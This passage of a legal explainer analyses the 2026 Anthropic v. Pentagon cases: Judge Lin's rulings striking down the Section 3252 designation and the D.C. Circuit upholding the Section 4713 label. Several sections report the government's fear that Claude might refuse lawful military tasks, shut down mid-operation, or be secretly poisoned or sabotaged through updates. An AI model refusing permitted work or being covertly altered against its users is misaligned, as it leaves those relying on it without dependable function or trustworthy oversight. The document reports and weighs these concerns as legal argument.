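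Michael answered that Mythos was a separate matter, and looking for software flaws does differ from fighting a war. When Mythos reports a flaw, an engineer can confirm it before changing anything. If the model misses one, the agency is no worse off than before, as long as it keeps looking in other ways. An officer choosing targets may have no time for such checks. Defensive work also involves neither of the uses that Anthropic prohibits, so there is nothing to negotiate. The government would also want to study a powerful hacking tool whether or not it trusted the maker. Thayer made a related distinction when he wrote about what the Pentagon "must be able to demand from a mission-critical AI provider".

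A rare capability can justify accepting a risk, so it also matters how unusual Mythos was. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but was less sure how much it improved finding them in practice, which was one of the abilities Michael had singled out.

Michael's answer explains why the NSA might test Mythos while the Pentagon kept Claude out of Maven, but not why Hegseth excluded every Anthropic product from every covered purchase. Staff can check a draft job advertisement even more easily than a software flaw, so if checking the output made Mythos safe enough to use, it would also have made Claude safe enough for much of the Pentagon's office work. The government also offered no evidence in the California case to explain why it was working with Anthropic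 on Mythos.

The argument against the Pentagon has limits too. Most of the officials who worked with Anthropic were at the White House, Commerce or Treasury, so their confidence in the company in April or September is weak evidence of what Hegseth believed on March 3. The NSA answers to Hegseth, but no official has publicly confirmed that it used Mythos as Axios described.

These dealings also do not resolve the Pentagon's more ordinary worry that Anthropic might refuse to support a lawful mission. An agency can believe that a company would never sabotage its software and still not want to depend on that company in a war. That worry was more likely to justify a designation under Section 4713, which defines supply chain risk more broadly than Section 3252 does.

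## The California case: the designation under Section 3252 ruled illegal

Anthropic filed its Section 3252 case in San Francisco on March 9 against the Pentagon, Hegseth, and 17 other federal bodies and their heads. The company made five claims:

1. The designation and Hegseth's announcement broke Section 3252 and the Administrative Procedure Act.
2. The government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids.
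3. Trump had no power to order every agency to drop its products.
4. The government had given it no chance to defend itself, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
5. The agencies that obeyed Trump had imposed a penalty that no law authorized.

Judge Rita Lin held a 21-minute video conference the next day, heard argument on March 24 and ruled on March 26. By then Microsoft, retired military leaders, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic moral theologians had filed briefs.

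### The preliminary injunction of March 26

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. The judge decides whether to grant it before deciding who has won, based mainly on whether the plaintiff is likely to win and whether it would suffer harm in the meantime that a later victory could not repair.

Lin considered whether the government had broken the law by doing more than dropping a supplier, and found that it probably had. In the opinion, reprinted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she wrote that it was not for her to decide whether the Pentagon or its supplier should judge what Claude can safely do. She also wrote that nothing in Section 3252 supported "the Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Chambers' *The Department’s War with Anthropic*,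 an update by lawyers who had already called the designation a de facto debarment, highlighted her description of Trump's order as "a permanent debarment" with no process before or after it.

The three-page order accompanying the opinion stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's instruction or sending their staff and contractors any guidance that furthered it. It also stopped the Pentagon from enforcing the commercial-activity ban and the Section 3252 designation. The government had to report by April 6 on how it was complying, and Anthropic had to post a $100 bond. Such a bond compensates the government if the injunction turns out to be wrong, so the small amount suggests that Lin did not expect compliance to cost the government much.

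The injunction from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let agencies do anything they could lawfully have done just before the two posts of February 27. The Treasury, for example, could still cancel its Claude subscription because it preferred a cheaper model, but not because the president had told it to. The injunction helped Anthropic most with civilian agencies and with contractors' private business. It helped much less at the Pentagon, which could keep removing Claude under Section 4713.

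Michael said on X that the ruling contained "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government. The Justice Department filed its notice of appeal on April 2, the day the injunction's one-week delay ran out. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported that people were still talking about reviving a deal.

On April 22 the government asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, because the two cases overlapped and that court had already scheduled argument. The Ninth Circuit agreed. Lin declined to pause her own case, as Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) reported, so the California litigation went on to a final decision.

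### The judgment of August 27

Anthropic asked for summary judgment on June 10, and the government did the same two weeks later. Parloff, who live-posted the July hearing for Lawfare, explained that each side wanted a final decision based on the written filings. A judge can grant summary judgment without a trial if the two sides don't genuinely dispute the important facts and the law favors one of them. She must read the evidence in the light most favorable to the side she rules against. This was a harder test for Anthropic than in March, when it only had to show that it would probably win.

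Lin also had more evidence by then because the government had compiled the administrative record, the documents the Pentagon had when it made its decision. She called the record "slim".

She issued her order on a Thursday night, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Anthropic won most of the case:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Section 3252 and the Administrative Procedure Act | Won against the Pentagon and Hegseth |
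| Free speech | Won, except against four bodies that had taken no part |
| Due process | Won, except against the same four |
| Unauthorized penalties by agencies | Won against the Pentagon and eight others; lost against nine |
| The president exceeded his powers | Lost |

### Free speech

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

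The government argued that the case involved only a contract dispute, not speech. In response, Lin cited two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus* (2018), a case about public employees' unions, the justices treated bargaining with the government as speech on matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), they ruled that an official could not escape a First Amendment claim by targeting a group's business relationships. Amodei had also published an essay, given an interview and issued a public statement about how the government should use AI. The First Amendment clearly protects all of that, even though refusing to sign a contract may not be speech by itself.

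The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage others from speaking. In one brief, 38 people who work on AI said the measures would chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

Lin found the motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memo that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW". Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this accusation as a complaint about public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help with a handover. She also thought announcing the punishment on social media before starting the formal process made sense only as a way to make an example of the company.

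Her reading of "strong-arm" is open to question. Trump was complaining about the contract when he said Anthropic was trying to force the military to obey its terms of service. Michael's memo is better evidence, because he listed Anthropic's public statements among his reasons for calling the company a risk.

#### Would the government have done the same anyway?

Once a plaintiff has shown retaliation, the government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not just that it could have.

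The government said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. It also pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, but that officials acted only after the company rejected the "all lawful uses" term.

Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in place throughout Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, which had cleared the company and praised its product. In the Pentagon's files, nobody called Anthropic untrustworthy until the dispute became public. The government cited a negotiating email in which Michael mentioned trust, but Lin noted that he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's public refusal.

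The government also relied on its continued talks with Anthropic, but Lin thought they showed the opposite of what it claimed. In her view, officials were bargaining in private while preparing a public punishment, and would have quietly made a deal once the punishment was over.

This is the easiest part of the ruling to attack. Hegseth's ultimatum came two days before Amodei's public refusal and implied that Anthropic could avoid the label by signing, whatever it had already said in public. Lin thought the government had conceded that signing would not have been enough, because its lawyers wrote that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights. But the lawyers were describing a risk there and didn't say what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had signed. In March, they had written that signing would have prevented all the disputed measures.

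Still, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures against a company that refused quietly. Such a company might well have lost its contracts, but it is much less likely that Trump and Hegseth would have denounced it publicly and told every military contractor to avoid it.

#### The looser test for contractors

The government also wanted Lin to use a more forgiving test, named after *Pickering* (1968), a Supreme Court case about a schoolteacher who had criticized his school board. Under that test, a court weighs an employee's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations well. The Supreme Court extended the test to government contractors in 1996.

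Lin held that the *Pickering* test did not apply because it covers decisions the government makes as a customer, such as ending a contract or declining to award one. A customer cannot forbid other companies to trade with a supplier it dislikes, so she treated the measures as an exercise of sovereign power. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that the test does not cover actions beyond starting or ending contracts, and agreed that Lin should consider the measures as a whole.

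She applied *Pickering* anyway and reached the same result, finding that the limits on military AI are a matter of public concern and that the measures went much further than the risk could justify. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly poison a model, but Trump's order also covered agencies with no role in national security. She added that officials had not behaved as if they feared a saboteur, citing their threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's "very close" email and the later talks about Mythos.

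Earlier in 2026, the Ninth Circuit had ruled for the government in a retaliation case brought by a union, the American Federation of Government Employees. The hostile remarks in that case were in talking points that accompanied an executive order, and the order itself had a legitimate basis in national security. Lin found Anthropic's case different because Trump and Hegseth had put the hostile language in the orders themselves.

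She also asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

### Due process and the Hesai ruling

Under the "stigma-plus" test, a due process claim based on harm to reputation must also show that the government took away something the plaintiff had a legal right to. Lin cited a 1971 case about a law that let officials post the names of people who drank too much and bar others from selling them liquor. The Supreme Court held that this required fair procedure because the notice both shamed people and restricted what they could do.

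A much closer precedent came from the D.C. Circuit on August 18, nine days before her ruling, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on its public list of "Chinese military companies". The judge relied on the decision throughout her due process analysis. The D.C. Circuit found that the label had damaged Hesai's reputation and made the company automatically ineligible for certain government contracts and financial assistance, and that these two effects together entitled it to due process. Unless the Pentagon could show a specific need for urgency, it had to notify the company first, disclose the unclassified material it planned to use and allow a written reply.

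Lin saw no principled difference between Hesai's label and Anthropic's. Anthropic had also lost the right to be considered for government contracts on equal terms, and the government had officially labeled it a possible adversary. The comparison is hard for the government to rebut, because an American contractor with a Top Secret clearance should not get less opportunity to respond than a Chinese company accused of ties to China's military.

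The government replied that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, since its revenue kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because the growth figures were from April and June, when her injunction was already in force. The government also pointed out that some agencies had been slow to obey Trump, but Lin said the question was what the orders required, not how quickly agencies complied.

The remaining question was when Anthropic should have had a chance to respond. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the plaintiff's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of better procedures, and the burden those procedures would put on the government. The government said it was enough that, after the designation, Anthropic could sue or ask the Pentagon to reconsider.

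Lin held that the government needs a strong reason to act against a party before hearing from it. If the government warned a suspected terrorist group before freezing its bank accounts, for instance, the group could move the money. The Pentagon had no comparable problem, because it controlled when it installed any new version of Claude.

A hearing could also have corrected a serious mistake. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic would disable Claude during an operation, and the government stopped defending that claim once the company explained how the military runs the model. This may be the most convincing part of the due process ruling, because the lawsuit showed what a hearing would have achieved.

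The government's last argument was that Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses. Lin answered that obeying a statute does not excuse a violation of the Constitution. Secrecy was also a weak justification here, since the government had filed its whole record on the public docket. She accepted that the Pentagon will often be able to use Section 3252 without warning, for example in a real emergency or against a foreign company with no due process rights.

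### Why hard bargaining is not sabotage

In court, the government made a less direct argument than Michael's claim that the contract terms were a veto. It said Anthropic's hostile public statements and questions about a military operation showed that the company might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way.

Lin found a gap in that reasoning. A supplier that openly states its terms has neither sabotaged nor subverted anything, and the government never explained why a company that publicly refused a contract would then secretly sabotage its product. Since the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than its rivals, Anthropic stood out, she wrote, only because it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

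The government's reading of the law would let the Secretary designate any supplier he found too arrogant or too hard to trust. The law allows an exclusion only when it is "necessary" to reduce a supply chain risk, and Lin thought the government's reading would make that word meaningless. That reading would also let the Pentagon bypass the protections contractors have in ordinary suspension and debarment cases.

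The government asked for the greatest possible deference, arguing that predicting supply chain risks is part of the Pentagon's expertise. Lin said that even with that deference, the government needed some reason to suspect covert sabotage and had offered none.

Her description of the law as aimed at covert acts may be slightly too narrow. A supplier that openly threatened to cripple a weapon during a war would surely be a risk under Section 3252. But Anthropic had made no such threat, so the ruling does not depend on whether the law covers only covert acts.

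Lin gave a weaker answer to the argument that ordinary purchasing powers could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She cited a regulation that bars contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to companies the government has suspended or debarred. But the Pentagon would first have needed grounds to suspend or debar Anthropic, and the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which may include some versions of Claude. Her stronger point was that Michael had not made the subcontractor argument in his memo.

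### The procedural errors

The Pentagon had not explained in its own files or to Congress why milder measures would not work, and the wrong under secretary had written the risk assessment. According to Lin, the government conceded that it had made procedural errors but argued that they were harmless.

A court can overlook an agency's mistake only if the mistake clearly did not affect the procedure or the result. When an agency skipped a required step entirely, any uncertainty about the effect counts against the agency. The government said Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin replied that he might have changed his mind with fuller information, and quoted the D.C. Circuit, which had refused in Hesai's case to assume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

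These steps mattered in this dispute because Hegseth would have had to explain to Congress why milder measures, such as buying another model, would not work.

### Why Lin called the decision arbitrary

Courts can set aside an agency decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The test is lenient, but the explanation has to be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a plan to ask about citizenship on the census because it found the Commerce Department's stated reason contrived.

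Lin thought the Pentagon's reasons were probably contrived too. Hegseth had announced the result first, and the Pentagon produced the justification and the designation within two business days. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to begin a review with a preferred outcome in mind. But that agency had taken six weeks and considered the issue once before.

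Lin relied on the combination of the Pentagon's haste, the steps it skipped and its changing reasons. The haste alone would prove little, since Michael had been negotiating with Anthropic for months and knew the dispute well. But the Pentagon also changed its main reason during the litigation, from the risk of a wartime shutdown of Claude to the risk of a malicious update.

Judges normally decide such claims only on the agency's record, so the government could challenge her use of two other documents on appeal. She used the declaration by Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy as technical background, and Michael's "very close" email as evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext. However, she said she would have reached the same conclusions without either.

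### The civilian agencies and the claims Anthropic lost

Under another part of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency can issue an order or impose a penalty only as the law authorizes. Lin ruled that eight civilian agencies had broken this rule when they stopped using Claude on Trump's instructions. They were the Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security, Energy, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. She also ruled against the Pentagon on the same claim.

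The agencies said they were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping", but one after another, most within hours, they had announced that they were carrying out the president's order. Anthropic also immediately lost them as customers and could not seek new business from them. Housekeeping would be a good defense if each agency had separately decided that it preferred another model.

The same claim failed against the departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce and Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and NASA. They had taken steps to obey, but the record did not show that they had made a final decision. Anthropic still won its free speech and due process claims against all five.

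Anthropic won no relief against the Social Security Administration, the National Endowment for the Arts, the Federal Reserve Board or the Executive Office of the President, none of which had acted on the order.

The only claim Anthropic lost completely was that Trump had exceeded his powers. The company relied on *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. But Anthropic mentioned the relevant purchasing laws only in passing, and a claim that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked any constitutional authority for his order.

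She also left some of Anthropic's theories undecided because she did not need them. They included its claims that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint and deprived it of property.

### What the final order did

Lin declared the government's measures unlawful and permanently barred the agencies from carrying them out. According to Wilczynski and colleagues, she also canceled the commercial-activity ban, the other agencies' actions, and the Section 3252 designation, which she returned to the Pentagon. In principle the Pentagon could try to designate Anthropic again, but it would need real evidence of possible sabotage.

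The government objected that a court cannot issue a declaration against the president. Lin replied that Trump was not a party and that her order applied only to the agencies.

The government also asked the judge to send the designation back to the Pentagon without canceling it, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's. She refused because that court had found only procedural errors, whereas the Pentagon had also misapplied the substance of Section 3252 to Anthropic. The government had reported no harm from five months under the preliminary injunction.

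Finally, the government argued that Lin did not need to issue an injunction if she canceled the Pentagon's decisions. Lin disagreed, because canceling them would not stop agencies from following Trump's order again. Like the March injunction, the new one left the Pentagon free to stop working with Anthropic by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

### How strong is the criticism?

Thayer responded to the ruling the next day for the America First Policy Institute. He agreed with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", and accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he said such a company could not expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In his view, companies should not set the terms of war because they are not accountable to the public.

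Thayer makes a good case for the Pentagon buying from another supplier, which Lin allowed. His argument does not justify the measures she struck down, such as stopping the Treasury from using Claude or making a contractor abandon Anthropic in its civilian business. His point that a supplier can create a risk without intending sabotage fits Section 4713 better than Section 3252, which requires an adversary.

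Lin's decision to judge the three measures together is more open to criticism. If the government had only excluded Anthropic from national security systems, it would have been acting much more like a customer, and *Pickering* might well have applied. Judging the designation alongside Trump's order and the commercial-activity ban also made the government's motive for the designation look worse than it might have otherwise. But the government's lawyer had agreed to that approach, which makes it harder to challenge on appeal.

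The D.C. Circuit majority found no violation of free speech or due process in the Section 4713 case. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the label. The majority's disagreement with Lin raises serious doubts about whether Lin's constitutional rulings would survive an appeal.

A reversal of those rulings would not necessarily revive the Section 3252 designation, because Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition and that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Neither finding depends on what Hegseth thought of the company's speech. The civilian agencies would gain more from a reversal. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, so her ruling against his order rests on free speech and due process.

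### After the judgment

The government asked Lin to delay the final injunction for seven days. She refused because the government had obeyed the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm. She closed the case the same day.

The government's appeal in the Ninth Circuit, No. 26-2011, concerns the March injunction, not the August judgment. The court told the government to file a motion within 21 days after the Washington case ends. The D.C. Circuit panel ruled in that case on September 25, but Anthropic requested a rehearing on October 13, which kept the case open.

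The case history by Wilczynski and colleagues, last updated on October 19, lists that appeal as ongoing and mentions no separate appeal of the August judgment. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, which gave it until about October 26. A final judgment usually replaces a preliminary injunction, so if the government won only the existing appeal, Lin's August order would probably remain in force.

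## The Washington case: the designation under Section 4713 upheld

Judge Lin's August judgment did not cover the Section 4713 designation, which only the D.C. Circuit could review. That designation was enough on its own to keep Claude out of nearly all the technology the Pentagon buys. Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on March 9, well within the 60 days the statute allows, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). The case went straight to the appeals court, so three judges worked directly from the Pentagon's files and the lawyers' papers.

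Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had gone beyond its powers under the statute, skipped required steps, acted on too little evidence, and used national security as a pretext for punishing the company's speech. On March 11 it asked for a stay, an order suspending the designation while the judges considered the case.

### The refusal of a stay on April 8

Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused the stay in an unsigned order. The test for a stay resembles the one for a preliminary injunction. The court weighs the company's chances of winning, the harm it faces, the harm to the other side and the public interest. It treats the last two as one question when the other side is the government.

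The judges decided the motion by comparing the harms to each side, without trying to predict who would win. They called the questions about Section 4713 "novel and difficult" and found almost no precedent on them.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover from the government, but they considered its harm mainly financial. They said Anthropic had not shown that the designation was silencing it during the lawsuit. They also cited Amodei's own words against the company, quoting his March 5 assurance that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, which he had written partly to calm those customers. They noted his message to staff that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that its app had reached second place in the App Store.

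The judges weighed this against the danger of making the military keep "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war. They mentioned the safeguards built into Claude, the Pentagon's reliance on updates, the argument over a past operation and the bitterness between the two sides. The D.C. Circuit concluded that "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" weighed less than having courts manage how the military gets its AI.

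The judges probably exaggerated what a stay would have done. Suspending the designation would not have forced the Pentagon to use Claude, since it could still have ended its own contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means. Their concern was more justified for contractors, because without the designation the Pentagon would have needed another way to remove Claude from software like Palantir's. They also wrote that Amodei had "publicly" called the Pentagon's statements lies, although he had said so in the staff message that later leaked.

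Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He also called it a "stay", although the court had refused to grant one.

Anthropic did get a fast schedule, with argument on May 19. The judges told both sides to address three questions in their briefs:

- whether the court had jurisdiction;
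- whether the Pentagon had actually taken a "covered procurement action" against Anthropic, the only kind of decision the statute lets the court review;
- whether Anthropic could affect how its models work before or after delivering them.

Either of the first two questions could have ended the case on technical grounds, because a determination that merely authorizes later exclusions might not itself be a procurement action. The court ruled on the merits in September, so Anthropic evidently prevailed on both. The question about its control over the models hurt its case much more.

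### The outside briefs

Fifteen briefs from outside parties supported Anthropic, and only Thayer filed one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, free-market groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

Several of them addressed how far judges should trust the Pentagon. The former judges argued that courts should not simply defer whenever the executive invokes national security, as Foretek reported in *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) was more conservative, accepting that Congress had given the Pentagon "substantial power to mitigate supply-chain risks" but arguing that Anthropic was still likely to win. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy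 and Technology wrote about AI surveillance and Anthropic's right to speak publicly about it.

The government's lawyers asked for the opposite approach, arguing that deference is "at its apex" when the Secretary predicts a threat to national security, according to Law & Crime. Law & Crime also noted that Trump had appointed both Katsas and Rao, whom it called "reliably deferential to the executive branch".

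### The argument of May 19 and the second petition

Each side had 15 minutes to argue. Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government, said the main problem was trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the Pentagon had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that a customer who distrusts a model can stop buying it, and that Congress required the Pentagon to consider such milder options first, Axios reported.

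Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* concluded from such remarks that Anthropic was in trouble. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* predicted that the Pentagon would probably lose. The forecasts may differ because Henderson, who had only one vote, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach.

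Two days later the judges asked both sides for further briefs. Meanwhile the Pentagon was finishing the process it had postponed in March. It had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, after the company sued, and Anthropic had replied. On June 3 Hegseth refused to change his decision.

Anthropic then filed a second petition, No. 26-1162, apparently to challenge that refusal. The D.C. Circuit combined it with the original case on June 24 and ordered another round of briefs, which Henderson thought unnecessary. The second petition protected Anthropic from the objection that it had challenged only the March decision. But Hegseth's June refusal also gave the majority a way to excuse the missing notice.

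### How Katsas read "supply chain risk"

Katsas wrote the September 25 opinion for himself and Rao. He began with the parts of the definition most favorable to the government, which cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product to "deny" its function. In his view, someone who trains a model not to do a task has manipulated its design and denied a function, whatever the reason.

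The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, but Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The statute's text supports this reading. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, introducing an unwanted function, though it could have applied the word to manipulation as well. It also wrote "any person", although the older Section 3252 used the word "adversary". A government buyer can have good reason to worry about a well-meaning supplier too, because a missile that fails to launch is equally useless whether its designer had a moral objection or a spy tampered with it.

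Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argued that Congress's statements about the law describe different threats. He conceded that hearings and committee reports do not settle what a statute means, but said that Supreme Court justices of differing views have recently been willing to consult them. The 2018 Senate report's reference to "hostile nation states and other bad actors" helps Anthropic, but Congress often describes one danger and then passes a law whose words cover more.

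### Why the Pentagon could fear the next Claude

Because the majority considered motive irrelevant, it treated Anthropic's open acknowledgment of the limits it trains into Claude as evidence against the company, since government users had sometimes run into those limits. The majority also cited the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

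The opinion describes that dispute in more detail than Lin did. Michael had written that an Anthropic executive's questions "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, but news reports that the company itself had put in the record described it as raising concerns with Palantir about the Maduro raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

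The two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, so they could not have stopped the current Claude from doing anything. But the majority reasoned that Anthropic could train a future version to refuse the uses they prohibited, because it cares deeply about both restrictions and the Pentagon will want new versions. Anthropic's evidence that it had no "kill switch" did not resolve this concern because the Pentagon, Katsas wrote, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

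He also took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining a military operation, a passage quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This differs from the claim about remote shutdown, which the government stopped defending in California. Here the model would refuse because of its training, even if nobody at Anthropic was watching.

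The argument is coherent and does not require Anthropic to be a saboteur, but the evidence for it is weaker. The best-known refusal involved the commercial model at a health agency, and Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse less. If the company did add a refusal for surveillance work, the Pentagon would probably find it by testing the model on that work. The majority, however, let Hegseth act on a reasonable prediction, which needs much less proof than an accusation.

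### The clean break

Anthropic had listed milder measures, but Katsas answered that Hegseth had preferred "making a clean break" to the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

That is a sensible reason for a customer to change suppliers, but it less clearly meets the statute, which allows an exclusion only when milder measures "are not reasonably available". A measure can be slower or more expensive and still be available. The word "reasonably" gives the government some leeway, since Congress presumably did not expect the Pentagon to inspect thousands of subcontracts in wartime. But the clean break also removed Claude from work where neither disputed use could arise, such as drafting job advertisements, and the Pentagon could have spared that work without inspecting every contract.

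### The missing notice

Hegseth had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that Section 4713 normally requires. Anthropic said there was no emergency, and pointed out that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

The majority held that even if Hegseth was wrong to skip the notice, the mistake had done no harm. Anthropic had since received the documents, and Katsas wrote that because it had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

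The majority rejected the due process claim for a related reason. It accepted that the Pentagon had to move fast and could hear from Anthropic afterward, and found that the March 4 notice, the March 19 documents and the later chance to object satisfied due process.

The court's approach has a practical justification, because if it had sent the matter back, Anthropic would have made the same objections to the same Secretary, who had rejected them in June. But Hegseth heard them only after he had publicly called his decision final and his lawyers had spent months defending it. Officials are more likely to listen before they have committed themselves, which is the usual reason for requiring a hearing first. If an agency can always cure a failure to give notice by rejecting the objections later, it has little reason to give notice on time.

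Weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the Pentagon owed Hesai a chance to respond before labeling it. The next day, Anthropic sent the judges a new decision, almost certainly that ruling. The two results are consistent if Anthropic's case was truly urgent and Hesai's was not. Reconciling them this way relies heavily on an emergency that Hegseth had asserted in a single sentence.

### Why the speech claim failed

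Katsas agreed with Anthropic on every part of the test for retaliation except whether the company's speech had caused the exclusion. He wrote that the Constitution "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy about AI, and that excluding Claude was plainly a serious measure.

He relied mainly on the order of events to decide what caused the designation, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it more work, including the $200 million agreement of July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, and acted only when the talks over "all lawful uses" collapsed.

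Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual," even though Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric." Such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official act is lawful, he wrote, and Hegseth had also complained at length about the contract in the same post.

The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general views on AI were not enough to get it excluded. It is weaker evidence that the public quarrel of February 2026 played no part, because the contract dispute and the publicity about it grew together. Amodei's refusal on February 26 both rejected a contract term and publicly criticized the government. Michael's memo also complains about Anthropic's conduct in the press, which fits poorly with the majority's account.

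### Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson thought Anthropic did not fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. She would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not reach the First Amendment claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case incorrectly says she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition.

Like Katsas, she started from the word "manipulate", but she read it together with the terms listed before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that it likewise covers intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not aim the statute at a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

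On her reading, a supplier that secretly trained a model to leave certain names out of intelligence reports would be a supply chain risk, but one that told the Pentagon in the contract that it did not permit a use would not be. A supplier that openly trained its model to refuse apparently would not be a risk either. The Pentagon could decline to buy from any of them, but it could use Section 4713 only against the one that deceived it.

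Henderson also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to give the Secretary what he wanted or risk "being designated a national security threat". The warning is realistic, because OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon included its own safety measures and every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, all of them manipulate their products to deny a function. They would have to rely on the Secretary to decide that excluding them was unnecessary, and on judges who are reluctant to question his judgment.

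Her reading also gives each part of the list a purpose. If any deliberate change that blocks a function counts as manipulation, Congress had little need to mention sabotage or malicious functions, because that term would already cover both.

Katsas has answers to this. "Extract data", one item in the list, does not imply malice by itself, so the listed terms suggest malice less consistently than Henderson suggested. "Otherwise" can also introduce something different from what precedes it. And if the law requires deception, it may not cover an open threat of sabotage, a gap that Lin's description of Section 3252 may also leave.

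Still, Henderson has the better reading of the label. Few people would describe a vendor's published terms as a supply chain risk, and Congress attached serious consequences to the phrase. She was also not an obvious ally for Anthropic. Law & Crime noted that Henderson, a Bush appointee, had recently been the only judge on another panel who was receptive to the government's arguments, in a case over Senator Mark Kelly.

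### How two courts reached opposite results

Lin and the Washington majority considered the same company, the same memo and determinations that Hegseth signed on the same day. The statutes explain only some of the difference in their rulings.

| Question | Lin, August 27 | The majority, September 25 | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes; the law requires an "adversary" | No; the law covers "any person" | Different statutes |
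| What was under review? | The Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and the commercial-activity ban | The Section 4713 exclusion | Different cases |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term | Real disagreement |
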